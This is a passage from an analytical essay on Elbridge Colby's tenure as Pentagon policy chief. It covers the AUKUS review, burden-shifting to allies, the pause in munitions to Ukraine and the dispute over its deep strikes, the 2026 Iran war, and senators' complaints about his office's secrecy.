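Colby's office had begun pressing allies well before it published the strategy. In June 2025 the Pentagon opened a review of AUKUS, the 2021 agreement under which the United States is to sell Australia at least three nuclear-powered attack submarines from the early 2030s. American shipyards were delivering little more than one such submarine a year, but the Navy wanted two. Attack submarines are also among the best weapons for sinking an invasion fleet off Taiwan, and Australia's government will decide whether the ones it buys are used to fight. The review therefore followed from Colby's denial defense. It alarmed supporters of the pact, and *Lawmakers exhort Trump* (Zhang, 2025) reported that members of Congress appealed to Trump in August to preserve it.

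Trump settled the matter in October 2025 by backing the submarine sale when Australia's prime minister visited the White House, and the Pentagon finished its review in December without recommending withdrawal. In October 2026 the Pentagon named the USS *Colorado* as the first American submarine to join a rotating force in Australia (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The next month Colby called the review the "best thing" for AUKUS and said the pact involved "the eventual sale of our crown jewels", according to a Breaking Defense report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He therefore accepts responsibility for the review, though Trump made the decision to go ahead. The Pentagon did not publish its findings when it finished, so it is hard to check whether the review improved the plan.

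The pressure on Japan began with private requests. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Colby had asked Tokyo to spend 3.5 percent of gross domestic product on defense, up from an earlier American request for 3 percent, and that Japan had then canceled a planned meeting of foreign and defense ministers. The 2026 strategy made 3.5 percent an official, public demand on every ally.

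Colby advised Britain, by contrast, to stay closer to home. Politico reported in July 2025, again citing unnamed people, that when British visitors to the Pentagon told him about sending an aircraft carrier to Asia, he asked whether it was too late to call it back. A British carrier could help a little in the Pacific, but Colby thinks the same ships and money would do more against Russia. The department wrote this into the strategy, telling Europeans that "their efforts and resources are best focused on Europe". In June 2026, after Britain's defense secretary resigned with a warning about military readiness, Colby publicly called for the country to build up its forces, according to the Washington Examiner's *Colby calls for UK to boost military after defense secretary resigned*.

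By then American troops were leaving Europe. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon withdrew a brigade from Romania, which Parnell said had gone there temporarily in 2022 to give allies time "to step up". Alexander Velez-Green, Colby's chief of staff, told allied officials in 2026 that more reductions were coming. These withdrawals are the clearest case of burden-shifting, because the Europeans have to fill the gap or accept a weaker defense.

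Colby also had to reassure governments in Asia. On a tour of Southeast Asia in August 2026, he said that the United States was not disengaging and wanted "partners, not protectorates" (Lema, 2026, *US not disengaging from Asia, seeks ‘partners, not protectorates,’ says Pentagon official*). The New York Sun's *Pentagon Policy Chief Reassures Indo-Pacific Allies but Neglects Korea* pointed out that he passed over South Korea just before joint exercises there. Koreans had reason to notice, since the strategy refers to "updating U.S. force posture" on their peninsula.

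### Ukraine

At the start of July 2025, the White House confirmed that the Pentagon had paused deliveries of some munitions to Ukraine, including Patriot air defense interceptors, after a review of American stocks. Politico's unnamed sources said Colby had led the push for the pause. In a public statement, he said only that the department was giving Trump options for continuing aid while preserving the readiness of American forces. Trump reversed the decision within a week, announced that more weapons would go to Ukraine and said he did not know who had ordered the pause.

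The pause was an early test of prioritization, the view that American resources are too scarce to cover every region. Patriot interceptors were in short supply, and any sent to Ukraine would be unavailable to American bases in Japan. But Ukraine was using them every week against Russian missiles, while a war in Asia might never happen. Trump evidently decided that Ukraine's immediate need was greater.

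In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Colby had also designed the Pentagon's procedure for reviewing Ukrainian requests to fire long-range American missiles into Russia. Hegseth had the final say, and the Pentagon refused at least one request. The same month Colby told a small group of allies that the United States would play a minimal role in guaranteeing any peace, according to a Politico report cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *Pentagon says US will play minimal role in Ukraine's security guarantees* (2025). The defense chiefs of Britain, France, Germany and Finland had been pressing Washington for details of the troops and aircraft it would provide.

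Colby has been open about the general policy. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2026, he confirmed that he had taken part in talks about getting weapons to Ukraine, but said that "it's really got to be Europe stepping up", the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported. He pointed to PURL, a system through which European governments pay for American weapons for Ukraine. Trump ordered it, and the Pentagon helps run it. PURL shifts the cost to Europe but does little to ease the shortage when the weapons come from the same American factories.

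On November 17, 2026, Colby told Ukraine's allies in Brussels that Ukrainian long-range strikes on Russia had "not been effective in driving an end to the war". The New Indian Express' *US defence official criticises Ukraine’s deep strikes on Russia* (2026) quotes him as saying that strikes on civilian targets, such as the online retailer Wildberries, had "probably hardened the Russian public's resolve". He wanted aid to go to the front line and to "mid-range" strikes on Russian supply lines instead. The German defense minister, Boris Pistorius, called the criticism "quite a stupid thing" and said the allies should talk about Russia's attacks on Ukrainian power, water and heating. Colby then walked out before Ukraine's classified briefing, which angered allies, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Senior Pentagon official criticizes Ukraine over long-range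 strikes, leaves Ramstein*.

Britain's defense secretary, Wes Streeting, replied that the strikes had helped to "degrade Putin's war machine, buying time and saving lives", and that partners should not tell Ukraine how to fight. Colby said at a Richard Nixon Foundation event in Washington that he "completely" disagreed. He argued that after "hundreds of billions of aid", it was not only the allies' place but their "obligation" to give advice, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US insists it has right to advise Ukraine on how to fight*, which relays the Guardian's account from early December.

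Colby and Streeting disagreed less about targets than their quarrel suggests. Colby said in Brussels that strikes on Russia's "war-making machinery" could help slow its advance, and Streeting was defending strikes for that reason. Colby presented his view about Russian morale as the Pentagon's assessment and qualified it with "probably." The public reports give no evidence that outsiders could use to test it. Trump had earlier pressed Ukraine to stop hitting oil refineries, so Colby was not at odds with the President.

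The dispute also shows a problem with burden-shifting. Past American aid gives Washington a fair claim to be heard, but if Ukraine's defense is chiefly Europe's responsibility, European governments can expect more say as they pay for more of it. Colby has not explained how much control the United States should give up as Europe takes on more of the cost.

### The war with Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, five weeks after Hegseth signed the strategy. In his cover letter, Hegseth had promised that the department would no longer be "distracted by interventionism, endless wars, regime change, and nation building". The strategy said that strikes in June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, that the Iranian government was weaker than it had been in decades, and that regional allies should take primary responsibility for deterring Iran.

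Colby was already scheduled to defend the strategy before the Senate on March 3. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, told him the strategy was "already obsolete". Reed expected the war to cause immense losses of readiness, opportunities elsewhere and American lives, and said officials could not explain its purpose. Other Democrats, including Jeanne Shaheen, Elizabeth Warren and Mark Kelly, asked how the war fit a strategy that did not list the Middle East as a chief priority.

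Colby replied that the strategy has a section on Iran, and that the campaign had the limited aim of reducing Iran's ability to hit American bases and partners with missiles or naval forces. He also endorsed Secretary of State Marco Rubio's explanation that the United States had struck first because it expected Iran to be attacked and then retaliate against Americans. Shortly after the hearing, Trump contradicted them both, saying he had thought Iran was going to attack first and that "if anything, I might have forced Israel's hand".

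The wording of the strategy gave Colby some support. The department had kept the right to take "focused, decisive action" in the Middle East and had said that Iran would not be allowed a nuclear weapon. But Colby had argued for prioritization because every ship and missile sent to one region is unavailable in another, not because the United States should ignore lesser threats. He did not address that tradeoff by pointing to a section on Iran.

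Mark Montgomery writes in *Simultaneity*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, that the strategy accepted risk in Europe and the Middle East to concentrate on China, and that the war was now testing those assumptions "in real time". The commentator Joni Askola is much harsher. In *Elbridge Colby's Policy Is a Disaster* (2026), written in the war's ninth month, Askola says that the war had tied down three aircraft carrier strike groups and was using up munitions that Colby had wanted to save for Taiwan.

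Askola is an open opponent, but three carrier groups would be a serious diversion. The Navy has eleven carriers, and repairs and training keep most of them from deploying at any one time. The munitions may matter more, since a carrier can sail back to the Pacific in weeks, while factories need years to replace large numbers of interceptors. The types of interceptors that stop Iranian missiles would also have to protect American bases in Japan and Guam. Moving air defenses is also slow. In April 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that sending one Patriot battalion to the Middle East had taken 73 flights by large transport aircraft.

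In August 2026, while touring Southeast Asia, Colby disputed reports that the war had strained American stockpiles and capabilities, according to *Colby pushes back on dwindling stockpile reports amid Southeast Asia tour* (Chavez, 2026). Exact stocks are secret, and an official trying to deter China has good reason to deny the strain whether or not it is real. But his denial is somewhat at odds with the July 2025 pause, when the Pentagon held back munitions from Ukraine out of concern for the same stocks.

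Trump decided to go to war, and what Colby told the Senate doesn't show whether he had advised for or against it. Jewish Insider's *Senate lawmakers blast Elbridge Colby’s DoD policy office over strategy decisions* reported that senators had earlier criticized his office for opposing the deployment of more forces to the Middle East during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. If the senators were right, Colby tried to apply his own priorities that year, then defended a war in 2026 that went against them.

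### Disputes with Congress

That criticism came at a hearing on November 4, 2025, which Colby did not attend. The Armed Services Committee was questioning Austin Dahmer, one of his deputies, who was up for a senior post in the policy office. Wicker said his committee had good relations with Hegseth but had "struggled to receive information" from Colby's office about the coming strategy and a review of where American forces are based. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, called Colby "the hardest guy to get a hold of in the Trump administration" and complained, "I can't even get a response, and we're on your team!" Tom Cotton of Arkansas described a "Pigpen-like mess coming out of the policy shop", a reference to the grubby boy in the *Peanuts* comic strip.

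The two sides gave conflicting accounts of whether Congress was told before the brigade left Romania. Dahmer said his colleagues had briefed lawmakers three times beforehand. Wicker replied that neither party's staff had received advance notice, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said Romanian officials had told her they were blindsided. The Pentagon's press secretary then said the department had notified the committees beforehand and offered briefings that week, and Parnell said military and civilian leaders had "tightly coordinated" the decision. Wicker had a firmer example of late notice in the Pentagon's letter explaining the new title and duties of the job Dahmer was a candidate for. The letter was dated October 8 but reached the committee only two days before the hearing.

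Senators also made a more serious charge, that Colby's office was working against the President. Wicker said that some Pentagon officials had "pursued policies that are not in accord with President Trump's orders". In the article carried by Yahoo, an unnamed person accused Colby of a "neo-isolationism" that treats allies as a burden. A spokesman for Vice President JD Vance answered that Colby was "a reliable team player". The Ukraine pause gives the charge some support, since Trump reversed it and said he did not know who had ordered it. But Trump also kept Colby in office and approved much of what his critics disliked, including the focus on the homeland and the demand that Europe take over its own defense.

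The complaint about secrecy is better supported. PBS News reported that in September 2026, after a briefing on the strategy, senators of both parties again accused Colby of being frustratingly opaque about military priorities. Kimmins (2026) reported in *GOP Senators Blast Pentagon’s ‘Contemptuous’ No-Answers Briefing* that Republicans were among the angriest. Colby needs senators' help with burden-shifting because Congress pays for the bases, troops and weapons he wants to move and can restrict how the Pentagon moves them.
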